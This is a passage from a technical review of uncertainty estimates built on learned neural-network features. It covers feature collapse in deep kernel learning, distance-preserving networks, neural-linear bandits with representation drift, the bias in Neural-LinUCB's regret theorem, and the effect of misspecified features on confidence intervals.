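With a linear head, this log-determinant also appears in the sharper form of β, where it sets the width of the confidence interval. Maximising the marginal likelihood therefore pushes directly towards narrower intervals. The theorem allows narrower intervals for features that lie in few directions, but only if those features were chosen independently of the noise.

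van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, connected the shrinking determinant to *feature collapse*, in which a network maps different inputs to nearly the same point. An input unlike anything in the training data can then land on top of the training data in feature space and get a narrow error bar. Their proposition states that the marginal likelihood has no upper limit if the network may place data points arbitrarily close together. The informal proof moves two points together and lets the estimated noise go to zero, so that the determinant vanishes.

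This argument works only if the two points have the same outcome. If their outcomes differ, s² grows faster than the determinant falls, and the marginal likelihood drops. The conclusion still holds, because a memorising feature avoids this problem. If φ(xᵢ) is a tiny multiple of yᵢ, all the points lie close together but remain in order of their outcomes. With a squared exponential kernel and more than three distinct outcomes, the marginal likelihood then grows without limit as the multiple and the estimated noise shrink. The objective therefore favours the same kind of feature that caused the failure in the coin-toss example.

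Ober and colleagues first tested this on a one-dimensional problem with 200 points. Deep kernel learning fitted a jagged curve that swung wildly outside the data, and its kernel gave correlations near 1 between all inputs. An ordinary network with the same hidden layers and training schedule overfitted less. On five standard regression datasets, deep kernel learning again overfitted more than the ordinary network in most cases when every training step used all the data. With small random batches, it overfitted less and had the best test log-likelihood of the deep models on four of the five datasets, although its training objective was mostly worse. The randomness of the batches, rather than the marginal likelihood, seems to have reduced the overfitting.

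Ober and colleagues ran two image experiments that separate the effect of the features from that of the Gaussian process. In one, they predicted people's ages from photographs of faces, using 20,000 for training. In the other, they classified the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. For each task, they first trained a network in the ordinary way, then either froze it and fitted only the Gaussian process or trained it further together with the Gaussian process. The table gives the average log-likelihood on test data, where higher is better.

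| | Faces, batches of 100 | Faces, batches of 200 | CIFAR-10, batches of 100 | CIFAR-10, batches of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, trained further | −53.7 | −48.5 | −2.30 | −2.88 |
| Frozen features | −7.6 | −5.4 | −1.14 | −1.07 |
| Features trained with the Gaussian process | −4.7 | −10.4 | −1.13 | −1.45 |

On the faces, larger batches improved the joint objective from 1.03 to 1.43 but made the test score worse. The face results come from three runs and have standard errors of up to 4.8, so their ranking is uncertain, but the CIFAR-10 results show the same reversal with very little spread. Using any Gaussian process was much better than using none. Freezing the features prevented further overfitting, but it did not make confidence intervals valid, because the features had been trained on the same outcomes as the head.

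Ober and colleagues found that averaging over the network's weights as well as the head removed the overfitting in the one-dimensional example and raised the test score on faces to 0.42. An ordinary network scored 0.39 when they averaged over its weights in the same way, so most of the gain came from the averaging. However, each prediction needs many sampled networks, and there is no longer a single φ, so there is no ellipsoid in d dimensions.

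### Keeping different inputs apart

van Amersfoort and colleagues instead constrained the network to preserve distances approximately. A *bi-Lipschitz* feature map satisfies

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

for some positive L₁ and L₂. The lower limit rules out collapse, and the upper limit keeps the features from changing abruptly. Their model, DUE, approximates this with residual blocks, which add a correction to their own input, and with *spectral normalisation*, which limits how far each layer can stretch distances. If the correction stretches distances by at most a factor c < 1, the block shrinks them by at most a factor of 1 − c.

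They trained models on CIFAR-10 and then checked whether photographs of house numbers received higher uncertainty. The score is the probability that a random house number gets a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 image, so 0.5 is chance. One version of deep kernel learning scored 0.498 without the constraint and 0.959 with it, and another went from 0.876 to 0.958. However, the unconstrained models used VGG-19, while the constrained ones used a Wide ResNet. An ordinary Wide ResNet, with neither the constraint nor a Gaussian process, scored 0.932, so much of the improvement may be due to the architecture.

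van Amersfoort and colleagues state that DUE's uncertainty is "not guaranteed to be correct", and that the layers that reduce image resolution are not bi-Lipschitz. There are other gaps between the theory and the model. On CIFAR-10 they set the stretching limit to about 3, because lower values hurt accuracy, and a residual block with c above 1 can collapse inputs. The network also turns 3,072 pixel values into 640 features, and no continuous map can keep all points of a 3,072-dimensional space apart in 640 dimensions. At best it can do so for the images that actually occur. Adding features would help, but with a linear head it would also widen the confidence interval.

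Even a perfect distance constraint would not restore the theorem's guarantee. A feature map that copies the input and appends its memorised label keeps different inputs distinct, but the head can still rely on the memorised label.

A linear head on d features also has error bars that shrink at every input once the data cover all d directions, and no distance constraint can prevent this. van Amersfoort and colleagues compared DUE with a model that approximates a Gaussian process by a finite list of features. Outside the range of the data, that model's error bars were wide after 1,000 observations but almost vanished after a million. They regard this as a failure, which DUE avoids by not using a finite list. The narrow error bars are correct if the features are realizable, since the data then determine the function everywhere, but they are overconfident otherwise.

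*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) still use the constraint to prevent collapse. But Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, found that an ordinary network may already contain usable features. They counted a layer as collapsed when less than 20 percent of its features' variance lay within classes. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, spectral normalisation delayed collapse until the final layer. Without it, collapse began at an earlier layer, but some intermediate layers that had not collapsed separated the classes about as well as the final layer did.

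Jimenez and Katzfuss attach a new probabilistic output layer to an intermediate layer of a trained network, without retraining the network. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.023 for an ordinary Wide ResNet, 0.022 with spectral normalisation and 0.005 with their method. Accuracy fell from 96.0 to 95.8 percent. In a test of whether a network trained on digits could recognise pictures of clothing as unfamiliar, a ResNet-18 scored 0.99 with spectral normalisation, with their method and with neither. VGG-16, to which the standard constraint doesn't apply, improved from 0.93 to 1.0 with their method. These results suggest that spectral normalisation is often unnecessary, but the same labels still train both the intermediate features and the new output layer, so there is no coverage guarantee.

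### Changing the training objective

Error bars can also be too narrow in a gap between groups of training points. A linear model is uncertain there only if some heads make similar predictions at the training points but different predictions in the gap. Standard training methods rarely produce features that allow this, according to *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues, 2020). A penalty on large weights discourages such features, because they require larger weights and don't improve the fit. Without the penalty, whether training produces them depends on the random starting point. Test log-likelihood can fail to reveal the problem. In one example, two models had nearly the same score, but only one was uncertain in the gap. The paper's method trains several extra heads on the shared features and encourages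 their predictions to differ away from the data.

Watson, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Derivative Bayesian Last Layer Networks*, keep the marginal likelihood but add a term that favours uncertainty about the function's slope near the training points. On robot-arm data with gaps, this raised the average test log-likelihood from −380 to −52, which still corresponds to errors of about ten predicted standard deviations. A Gaussian process scored −5 on the same data, and an ensemble of separately trained networks scored −8. On a series of carbon dioxide measurements, the new method scored best at −2.0, compared with −4.5 for the Gaussian process and −6.7 for the ensemble. The error bars depend partly on how uncertain the user chooses to make the slopes.

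Fiedler and Lucia (2023), in *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer*, take a more favourable view of the log-determinant. They agree that it pushes the training inputs' features into a few directions, but they use this to detect extrapolation. In a direction without data, a feature vector of length 1 has length 1/√λ when measured in A⁻¹. An input whose features leave the directions of the training data therefore gets a wide error bar, and a smaller λ makes it wider. Because the training inputs' features stay in those directions, the marginal likelihood gives almost no information about how to set λ, so Fiedler and Lucia choose it on validation data.

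In a simulation with one input and two outputs, this change raised the average log density of the test data from −18.14 to −1.83 and left the training score almost unchanged. With features from an ordinary network, the same change raised the test score from −19.20 to −1.95, so nearly all of the gain came from adjusting one number and very little from training the network on the marginal likelihood. The change cannot help when an unfamiliar input's features stay within the directions of the training data, as they do in feature collapse. Fiedler and Lucia prove that the error bar equals a measure of extrapolation in feature space, but not how often it contains the true value. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) examines whether any treatment of the last layer alone can be enough.

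Data splitting can also be part of the training objective, as in ALPaCA. In *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes*, Zakirov and Tkačik (2025) generated 490 synthetic tasks from a theory of how the retina encodes images. For each task, they fitted a linear layer and a Gaussian process on one part of the data and used another part to improve the shared features. They then froze the features and applied them to recordings from 86 cells of a mouse retina. The model gave better predictive densities than a standard Gaussian process, and Zakirov and Tkačik report that it avoided feature collapse.

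The frozen features come from synthetic data, so they cannot contain noise from the recordings. But the linear layer and the kernel's settings are fitted to each cell's recordings by maximising the marginal likelihood, and the Gaussian process then uses the same recordings to make its predictions. A theorem for fixed features doesn't cover predictions that reuse the data this way. Ridge regression directly on the frozen features would use the recordings only once, and the validity of its intervals would then depend on the theorem's other conditions, above all realizability.

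## What happens when the features keep changing during use?

A bandit that starts with no data cannot learn its features first and freeze them afterwards. Its first features come from a few dozen outcomes, and retraining the network usually improves them as more outcomes arrive. Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, made this way of working popular. Their neural-linear algorithm repeats four steps:

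1. Choose an action by Thompson sampling, with a separate head for each action.
2. Store the input, the action and the reward, and update that action's head.
3. Every 20 rounds, train the network further on random batches of the stored data.
4. Pass all the stored inputs through the retrained network, and compute A and the heads again from the new features.

The network needs its own output layer for training, but the algorithm ignores that layer when it chooses actions. In the benchmark, the last hidden layer had 100 units, so d was 100.

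### The benchmark

Riquelme and colleagues compared more than 50 variants of about a dozen methods on eight problems built from real data. In the Statlog problem, for example, the input is nine measurements from a space shuttle, and choosing the correct radiator state earns a reward of 1. The table shows regret as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random, averaged over 50 runs. The mean rank is across all the problems, and lower is better.

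| Method | Mean rank | Mushroom | Statlog | Covertype | Financial | Jester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear regression on the raw inputs | 13.9 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 61.9 |
| Network without deliberate exploration | 28.7 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 | 12.7 | 69.9 |
| Neural-linear | 22.0 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 29.9 | 11.4 | 75.4 |
| Neural-linear, settings tuned on Statlog | 17.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 27.6 | 10.0 | 71.1 |
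| Variational network (uncertainty in all weights) | 39.8 | 3.6 | 12.6 | 58.2 | 22.6 | 71.4 |

The neural-linear method ranked above the plain network and far above the variational one, but linear regression without a network ranked higher. Several of these problems are close to linear in the raw inputs, so learning features takes time and brings little benefit. On Statlog, where a linear model is inadequate, the neural-linear method had one-eighth the regret of linear regression.

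Riquelme and colleagues tested exploration more directly with an artificial problem called the wheel. Inputs are random points in a disc of radius 1. One safe action always gives a reward of about 1.2, and the other four give about 1.0. Outside an inner circle, however, one of those four gives 50. If the inner circle has radius 0.95, only about 10 percent of inputs fall outside it, and an algorithm that explores too little ends up always choosing the safe action. They found that the neural-linear method did almost ten times better on this problem than the plain network and its variants with dropout or bootstrapping.

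They attribute the good results to separating feature learning from uncertainty estimation. Network training always stops early in an online setting, so the features are only partly optimised, but the regression on top of them has an exact solution. The variational method also learns its uncertainty by gradient descent, and acting on partly optimised uncertainty estimates can be disastrous. To check this, they applied the method to a purely linear model, for which the best variational answer has a closed form. More training brought the method's regret closer to that of the closed-form answer, but the two never matched.

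The benchmark measured regret, not coverage. The rewards had no noise in six of its eight problems, so it provides little evidence about features that memorise noise.

### Why old statistics stop making sense

The fourth step of the loop takes a lot of computation because it processes the whole history after every retraining. But skipping it leaves the matrix A out of date. A records how well the data cover each direction in feature space, and retraining changes what those directions mean. This change is called *representation drift*.

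Suppose there are two features and λ = 1. An input with features (1, 0) has been observed 100 times, so A has 101 and 1 on its diagonal. Another input, with features (0, 1), has never been observed. Measured in A⁻¹, the familiar input has length 0.10 and the unfamiliar one has length 1, so the unfamiliar input correctly gets the wider error bar. Now suppose retraining swaps the two hidden units. If the output weights swap as well, the network's predictions don't change. But the familiar input now has features (0, 1), so the old A gives it the wide error bar and gives the unfamiliar input the narrow one. The old head also predicts the familiar input's reward for the unfamiliar input. Real retraining mixes and rescales features instead of swapping them exactly, but the effect is the same.

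Recomputing all the features makes A meaningful again, but it breaks the theorem's condition that a feature vector must not depend on the noise in its own outcome. Keeping the old feature vectors in A meets that condition, but the theorem then requires one head to fit every version of the feature map. An algorithm that retrains on its own data therefore fails to meet one of these requirements, unless something else limits how the features can change.

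### Likelihood matching

Storing every observation may also be impossible. Riquelme and colleagues tried storing a limited number but abandoned this because of *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses what it learned from older data. *Neural Linear Bandits* (Zahavy and Mannor, 2019) proposed a way to carry the old uncertainty over to the new features while storing only 100 observations per action.

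Before retraining, their algorithm computes the squared length sⱼ² = φ_old(xⱼ)ᵀA⁻¹φ_old(xⱼ) for each stored input xⱼ. After retraining, it looks for a matrix P with no negative eigenvalues that gives the new feature vectors the same lengths, by minimising

Σⱼ (φ_new(xⱼ)ᵀ P φ_new(xⱼ) − sⱼ²)².

P then replaces A⁻¹ as the prior for the next phase, and the retrained network's output weights become the prior mean. The method is called *likelihood matching* because it aims to keep the predicted reward distribution the same for each stored input.

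Zahavy and Mannor show that, with the right priors, the method can give exactly the same head as recomputing features for the entire history. This holds if every version of the features is realizable, old and new features are linearly related, and the relevant matrices are invertible. They add that these conditions are too strong to be realistic, and that someone who already had realizable features would not need to learn any. In general, they cannot guarantee an exact match.

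Matching the old error bars on the stored inputs isn't enough to determine P. With 50 features, P has 1,275 free entries, but the memory supplies only 100 equations per action. Many matrices can therefore satisfy all the equations and still give very different error bars on other inputs. Sometimes no matrix satisfies them, for instance when retraining gives two stored inputs the same features although their old error bars differed. Even a perfect match would not complete the proof, because the algorithm also draws the noise level at random, which gives the posterior heavier tails than existing regret proofs for Thompson sampling allow.

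On eight of ten test datasets, limited memory earned more reward with likelihood matching than without it. On smartphone sensor data, it earned a total reward of 2,660 with matching and 2,852 without, compared with 3,644 for unlimited memory. Finding a single P took 10 to 30 seconds on a laptop, and each retraining requires a P for every action.

*Online Limited Memory Neural-Linear Bandits with Likelihood Matching* (Nabati, Zahavy and Mannor, 2021) made the method fast enough to run in every round. Its version, LiM2, takes one gradient step on the network and one on P, using the same batch of stored data. The paper relaxes exact realizability by allowing each version of the features an error of up to ε, but it still derives no confidence set. The published pseudocode also adds each observation to the matrix again in every round that it stays in memory, which would make the error bars shrink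 faster than the data justify.

The experiments compared ways to handle drift on 11 datasets over 5,000 rounds. The table scales rewards on each dataset so that random choice scores 0 and the best method scores 1.

| What happens to A after retraining | Memory | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed from all data | Unlimited | 0.914 |
| Likelihood matching (LiM2) | 100 per action | 0.917 |
| Old features stay in the sum, uncorrected | 100 per action | 0.832 |
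| Rebuilt from the stored data only | 100 per action | 0.588 |

Keeping outdated information worked much better than discarding it. An algorithm that rebuilds A from a small memory loses the record of which actions it has ruled out, so it tries them all again. On Statlog, when the network trained every 400 rounds, regret jumped after each retraining. LiM2 matched the unlimited-memory version on average, although the two trained on different schedules. On an epileptic seizure dataset, LiM2 scored 0.684, compared with 1.000 for the unlimited version.

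Nabati and colleagues also measured drift by tracking the neural tangent kernel between two fixed inputs while networks of width 50, 100, 500 and 1,024 trained on Statlog. The kernel changed at every width for a large part of training, though less in the wider networks. Theorems that assume a nearly constant kernel therefore did not apply to these networks.

### Neural-LinUCB: a theorem for changing features

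The best-known regret theorem for the neural-linear loop makes that assumption. It covers Neural-LinUCB, an algorithm by Xu and colleagues that went back to using only the last layer for exploration, instead of the whole network. Like NeuralUCB, it plays the action with the highest sum of predicted reward and error bar, but the error bar comes from a linear head on the features φ(x; w), where w is the current hidden-layer weights. The algorithm updates A and the ridge estimate of the head after every round. Every J rounds, it trains the hidden layers on all past rewards, always starting from the same random weights w₀. It doesn't recompute old features, so A mixes vectors from many versions of the network.

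The theorem needs a bound S on the length of θ*, and makes three assumptions:

- Every input has length 1, and its second half repeats the first. With mirrored starting weights, this makes all features exactly zero before training.
- The gradient of the features with respect to the weights, taken at w₀, changes by at most ℓ‖x − x′‖ between any two inputs x and x′ that occur.
- The smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix **H** is at least some λ₀ > 0, the same condition that makes the effective dimension of NeuralUCB large.

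For T rounds, K actions and L hidden layers of width m, the regret is then, with high probability, at most

C₁β_T √(Td log(1 + TG²/(λd))) + C₂ ℓ L³ d^(5/2) T √(log m · log(1/δ) · log(TK/δ)) · E / m^(1/6).

C₁ and C₂ are unspecified constants, and G bounds the length of the feature vectors. The first term is the regret of a linear bandit with d features, and β_T is nearly the multiplier from the theorem by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues. The second term is the regret added by learning the features. E is the error norm √((r − r̃)ᵀ**H**⁻¹(r − r̃)), where r lists the true expected rewards of all TK inputs and r̃ lists the network's predictions. If E stays bounded and m is at least T³, the factor T/m^(1/6) is at most √T, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the whole bound grows as √T.

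### The bias in the confidence set

To allow for features that don't reproduce the reward, the proof writes the reward as

r(x) = θ*ᵀφ(x; w) + c(x),

where c(x) is a correction that is linear in the network's gradients at w₀. It exists because a wide network has so many gradients that some small change of weights, of length at most E/√m, can supply whatever the current features miss.

Ridge regression knows nothing about c(x) and treats it as part of the reward that the head should explain. The confidence lemma therefore says that

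‖θ̂ − θ* − A⁻¹ Σ φ(xᵢ)c(xᵢ)‖_A ≤ β,

where ‖v‖_A means √(vᵀAv). The sum is a bias that the user cannot compute, because c is unknown. The usual ellipsoid around θ̂ contains θ* plus this bias, and it may not contain θ* itself. The proof bounds the length of the bias by a constant times d²E, up to a logarithmic factor, and this bound does not shrink with more data or a wider network. Neural-LinUCB thus has a theorem about regret, but no theorem that its error bars contain the truth.

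The regret bound tolerates this bias because regret depends only on differences between actions. The bias is multiplied by the difference between two actions' feature vectors, and in a very wide network that difference is tiny. The features start at zero and the weights hardly move. Another lemma limits the total movement of the weights to

δ^(3/2) / (√m · T · n^(9/2) · L⁶ · log³ m),

where n is the number of gradient steps in each retraining. In this regime drift is harmless because there is almost none, but the network then learns almost nothing that one would ordinarily call features.

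### The numbers for the paper's own experiment

Xu and colleagues ran Neural-LinUCB for T = 15,000 rounds with two hidden layers of width m = 2,000, retraining every 100 rounds for up to 1,000 steps. The condition m ≥ T³ requires a width of about 3.4 trillion. With expected rewards between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed 15,000. The table shows the second term of the bound with E, ℓ, C₂, L³ and the logarithms all set to 1. This favors the bound, because L³ is actually 8 and the logarithmic factor is about 18 for δ = 0.05 at width 2,000.

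| | Width 2,000 | Width 3.4 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| T/m^(1/6) | 4,226 | 122 |
| The same times d^(5/2), for d = 9 (Statlog) | 1.0 million | 30,000 |
| The same times d^(5/2), for d = 54 (Covertype) | 91 million | 2.6 million |

With the factor d^(5/2) included, the term exceeds the largest possible regret on both datasets, even at the width required for the √T rate. Leaving the factor out makes the term look informative even at width 2,000. For Statlog, the first term would be about 2,500 before multiplying by its constant, using the noise level and other settings from the earlier worked example.

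The lemma on weight movement also has a width condition, m ≥ J¹⁸L¹⁶ log³(TK)/δ⁶. For J = 100, the first factor alone is 10³⁶. If the lemma did apply at width 2,000, it would limit the total movement of the weights to about 2 × 10⁻²⁶. A typical starting weight here is about 0.04, and double-precision arithmetic cannot register so small a change in it. The theorem keeps the movement this small by limiting the step size. On Statlog the limit is about 7 × 10⁻³⁵ times a constant, while the experiment used a step size of 10⁻⁵.

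Another problem remains however wide the network is. If ℓ, S and E stay fixed as the network grows, the features of any two actions differ by an amount of order m^(−1/6), and their corrections c(x) differ by at most a constant times ℓE/√m. All actions then have almost the same expected reward, so choosing at random would also achieve regret of order √T once m reached T³. For rewards to differ by a fixed amount, ℓ must grow at least as fast as √m, which makes the second term as stated grow with the width. Even the sharper inequality inside the proof, which divides ℓ by √m, leaves a regret term proportional to T.

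On three classification datasets (Statlog, Covertype and Magic), Neural-LinUCB had lower average regret over ten runs than NeuralUCB, the original neural-linear method and a linear bandit on the raw inputs. It was also faster than NeuralUCB, even though NeuralUCB approximated its matrix by the diagonal to save computation.

| Time for 15,000 rounds | Statlog | Magic | Covertype |
|---|---|---|---|
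| Neural-LinUCB | 783 s | 7,263 s | 3,443 s |
| NeuralUCB, diagonal approximation | 19,028 s | 18,579 s | 11,941 s |

Xu and colleagues describe these results as well aligned with their theory. But all the algorithms used an exploration bonus multiplier of 0.02, while the theorem's β is at least √λ S, which is 1 for λ = S = 1 even without noise. The experiments show that the loop works with small bonuses and changing features. They don't test the theorem's confidence set or the regime its proof covers.

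### Later versions of the theorem

Two successors improve other parts of the result but still depend on a very wide network. Bui, Mallada and Liu (2024), in *Variance-Aware Linear UCB with Deep Representation for Neural Contextual Bandits*, let the noise differ between rounds. Their algorithm fits the head by weighted ridge regression, dividing each squared error by a bound σₜ² on that round's noise variance, so that noisy rewards count for less. It keeps the divisor at or above R²/d, where R is the largest possible size of the noise, so that no single observation dominates.

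When the algorithm knows each round's noise variance σₜ², the main part of the regret bound is of order R√(dT) + d√(Σσₜ²), compared with Rd√T for Neural-LinUCB. This saves a factor of up to √d if most rounds have little noise. A practical version estimates the variance from the range of the rewards and the predicted mean, which adds a term to the bound for the estimation error. Bui and colleagues report lower regret and better-calibrated uncertainty in experiments on synthetic data, standard tabular datasets and images. The calibration results are useful evidence about the method, but the bias in the confidence lemma remains a problem for a coverage proof.

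*Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Oh, Park and Paik, 2025) covers the case where the algorithm picks two options and learns only which one won. Comparisons between nearly equal options are the noisiest, so weighting by variance is natural here too. However, the head no longer has a closed form, which makes the analysis harder. An earlier analysis of neural dueling bandits therefore required a width of order T¹⁴. Oh and colleagues reduce this to T⁶ by using a different proof that the head stays bounded.

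For 15,000 rounds, T⁶ is about 10²⁵. This width requirement is much weaker than T¹⁴ but stricter than the T³ of Neural-LinUCB. Oh and colleagues also list T³ for the variance-aware algorithm, so neither successor relaxes the original condition. A later theorem for reward models of language models relies on similar wide-network assumptions.

### Retraining rarely and testing before acting

Another approach allows large changes to the features, but makes only a few and picks each new feature map from a list fixed in advance. *Scalable Representation Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits with Constant Regret Guarantees* (Tirinzoni, Papini and colleagues, 2022) presents BanditSRL, an algorithm that chooses a new feature map each time the number of rounds doubles. Over 15,000 rounds it makes 13 changes, compared with 150 for Neural-LinUCB with J = 100.

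BanditSRL has a list of N candidate feature maps, at least one of which must be realizable. At each change, it discards the candidates that predict past rewards clearly worse than the best one. It then picks the remaining map with the largest minimum eigenvalue of Σ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ, after adjusting for the scale of the features, and recomputes A and the head for this map from all past data. The new features depend on past noise only through the choice among N maps, so a union bound accounts for this dependence by replacing δ with δ/N in β.

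Between changes, BanditSRL tests in every round whether it still needs to explore. Let â be the action with the highest predicted reward for the current input x, and let Δφ be the difference between its feature vector and that of another action. The test passes if

θ̂ᵀΔφ > β√(ΔφᵀA⁻¹Δφ)

for every other action. This means that the confidence interval for each difference in reward lies entirely above zero. If the map is realizable and the confidence set holds, â is then certain to be the best action, and the algorithm plays it. Otherwise it leaves the choice to a standard bandit algorithm, such as a linear bandit with exploration bonuses.

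### When can exploration stop?

Some feature maps allow exploration to end and others don't, even if both are realizable. For example, if two actions always have feature vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the first is always better, an algorithm that plays only the first action learns nothing more about the second weight. The error bar along the second feature widens, because β grows slowly with the number of rounds. Eventually the test fails, and the algorithm has to try the worse action again. If the inputs instead vary so that each feature sometimes belongs to the best action, choosing the best action each round continues to provide data about both weights.

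The general condition is that the smallest eigenvalue λ* of the matrix E[φ(x, a*)φ(x, a*)ᵀ] is above zero, where a* is the best action for input x and the average is over random inputs. This means that the features of the best actions must span all d directions. Tirinzoni and colleagues call this the HLS condition, after the initials of three researchers who had studied it. When it holds, playing the best actions makes every eigenvalue of A grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so all error bars shrink faster than β grows. BanditSRL cannot compute λ* because the best actions are unknown, but a sensible bandit algorithm plays them more and more often, so the smallest eigenvalue of the observed data is a reasonable substitute.

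The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − 4δ, total regret stays below a constant that does not depend on T. It requires independent random inputs, a unique best action for each input that beats the others by at least Δ, and exactly one realizable map on the list that satisfies the HLS condition. Every unrealizable map must also have a mean squared error of at least ε, however actions are chosen. The proof divides the algorithm's run into three stages. At first the algorithm may use wrong maps, and its regret can grow by a fixed amount per round. Once it has discarded them, regret grows as slowly as that of the standard bandit algorithm. Finally it settles on the HLS map, the test passes in every round, and regret stops growing.

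This last stage may start very late. For feature vectors of length at most 1 and a linear bandit with exploration bonuses, it starts, up to numerical constants and logarithms, after at most

d² log²(N/δ)/(λ*Δ²) + (log(N/δ)/λ*) · (1/λ* + d/Δ² + d/(εΔ))

rounds. With 10 features, λ* cannot exceed 0.1. For λ* = 0.05, 13 candidate maps, δ = 0.05, Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 7 million rounds.

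The rule for discarding maps is also cautious. In the same example, with the lengths of the features and heads bounded by 1, the rule still keeps a map after 15,000 rounds unless its mean squared error exceeds the best map's by 0.43. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, always predicting 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.25, so the rule would keep every map that can make this prediction. The margin falls to 0.01 only after about 850,000 rounds.

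In simulations where the candidate maps had two to six features and one map satisfied the HLS condition, regret leveled off as the theorem predicts, including when seven of the maps were unrealizable. If no realizable map on the list satisfies the condition, BanditSRL's regret after the early stage is still guaranteed to be at most log₂ T times that of the standard algorithm with the worst realizable map.

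For neural networks, Tirinzoni and colleagues replace the list with a training objective that adds a term favoring good spectral properties to the usual prediction error. As the algorithm improves, its data come to consist almost entirely of the best actions, and the network loses its ability to predict the others. They therefore compute the prediction error only on rounds where the test failed and the standard algorithm chose the action.

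With ten features, the added objective improved all four standard algorithms tested on Statlog, Magic, Covertype and Mushroom. BanditSRL, with the same settings on every dataset, matched or beat NeuralUCB with the best settings for each. The constant-regret theorem does not extend to this version because it applies to a finite list of maps that includes a realizable one. Here, the network learns its maps from the same rewards that train the head, and it can produce a practically unlimited number of them.

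## How much harm does a small error in the features do?

Training a network on separate data and then freezing it prevents both memorised labels and drift, but it does not make the features realizable. Even the best head will usually be wrong at some inputs, and the *misspecification* ε is its largest error. If ε is 0.01, predictions can be off by far more than 0.01 even with plenty of data, because small errors at the observed inputs can add up at another input.

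### From ε to the error bar

Let θ* now be the best head, so that each outcome is θ*ᵀφ(xᵢ) + c(xᵢ) plus noise, with |c(x)| ≤ ε everywhere. As with the correction term in Neural-LinUCB, c shifts the ridge estimate by A⁻¹ Σ φ(xᵢ)c(xᵢ). This shift has length at most ε√t in the norm of A.

Let Φ be the matrix whose rows are the t feature vectors, and let c be the vector of errors. The squared length of the shift is cᵀΦ(ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹Φᵀc. The eigenvalues of Φ(ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹Φᵀ have the form s/(s + λ) with s ≥ 0, so none exceeds 1, and the squared length is at most ‖c‖² ≤ tε². A lemma in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020) proves this bound for any sequence of feature vectors. The ellipsoid therefore still contains θ* if its radius grows from β to β + ε√t, which explains the √t terms that Lew and colleagues and Lin and colleagues add. An interval for the true value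 needs a further ε, because predictions made with θ* can be off by that much.

If the data cover all d directions evenly, a unit feature vector has length about √(d/t) in the norm defined by A⁻¹. Multiplying this by ε√t gives ε√d. The number of observations, t, cancels, so more data don't reduce this part of the error.

Ridge regression can make an error this large. Suppose there are 20 features, and at each observed input one feature equals 1 and the others equal 0. The best head predicts 0.01 too low at each of these inputs, so ridge regression makes every weight about 0.01 larger than the best head's. At a new input where every feature equals 1/√20, these differences raise the prediction by 0.045. If the best head is already 0.01 too high there, ridge regression's prediction is 0.055 too high. After 200,000 observations, the ordinary confidence interval from the earlier worked example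 extends only 0.024 to either side, so it misses the true value.

The prediction error can be much larger in a direction that the data barely cover. Suppose one feature equals 0.022 at all 2,000 observed inputs, the other features average to zero, and the true values are 0.01 above the best head's predictions. The fit can account for the extra 0.01 by making that feature's weight 0.45 too large, and a ridge penalty with λ = 1 halves that excess to 0.22. At an input where the feature equals 1, the prediction is wrong by 0.22, or 22 times ε.

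| Number of observations (d = 20, ε = 0.01) | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-width of the ordinary confidence interval, data evenly spread | 0.198 | 0.070 | 0.024 |
| Extra half-width for ε√t, data evenly spread | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Possible error in a barely covered direction | 0.22 | 0.71 | 2.2 |

The last row uses the small feature value that gives the largest error for each number of observations. A bandit that keeps choosing actions in a direction with little data soon collects data there, so errors this large cannot persist for many rounds. The extra regret over T rounds is of order εT√d, up to logarithmic factors.

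### Could a better algorithm avoid the factor √d?

*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) considers a learner choosing among k actions with known features. Trying an action reveals its reward without noise, and the learner knows ε, a bound on the error of the best linear fit to the rewards. The paper shows that, in general, no algorithm can find an action whose reward is within a small constant multiple of ε of the best unless it tries an enormous number of actions. The proof adapts a construction from *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019).

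The construction relies on a high-dimensional space having room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular vectors. If d is at least 8 log(k)/ε², there are k unit vectors whose inner products with one another all lie between −ε and ε. The construction assigns one of these vectors to each action, with reward 1 for one action and 0 for all others. A head equal to the good action's feature vector predicts exactly 1 for that action and between −ε and ε for the rest, so the misspecification is at most ε whichever action is good. But a query that returns 0 rules out only the action queried, and the learner needs (k + 1)/2 queries on average, as it would without features.

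Rescaling the rewards gives a bound for any target error α > ε. For some feature vectors, finding an action less than α below the best takes at least

½ exp((d − 1)/8 · (ε/α)²)

queries on average.

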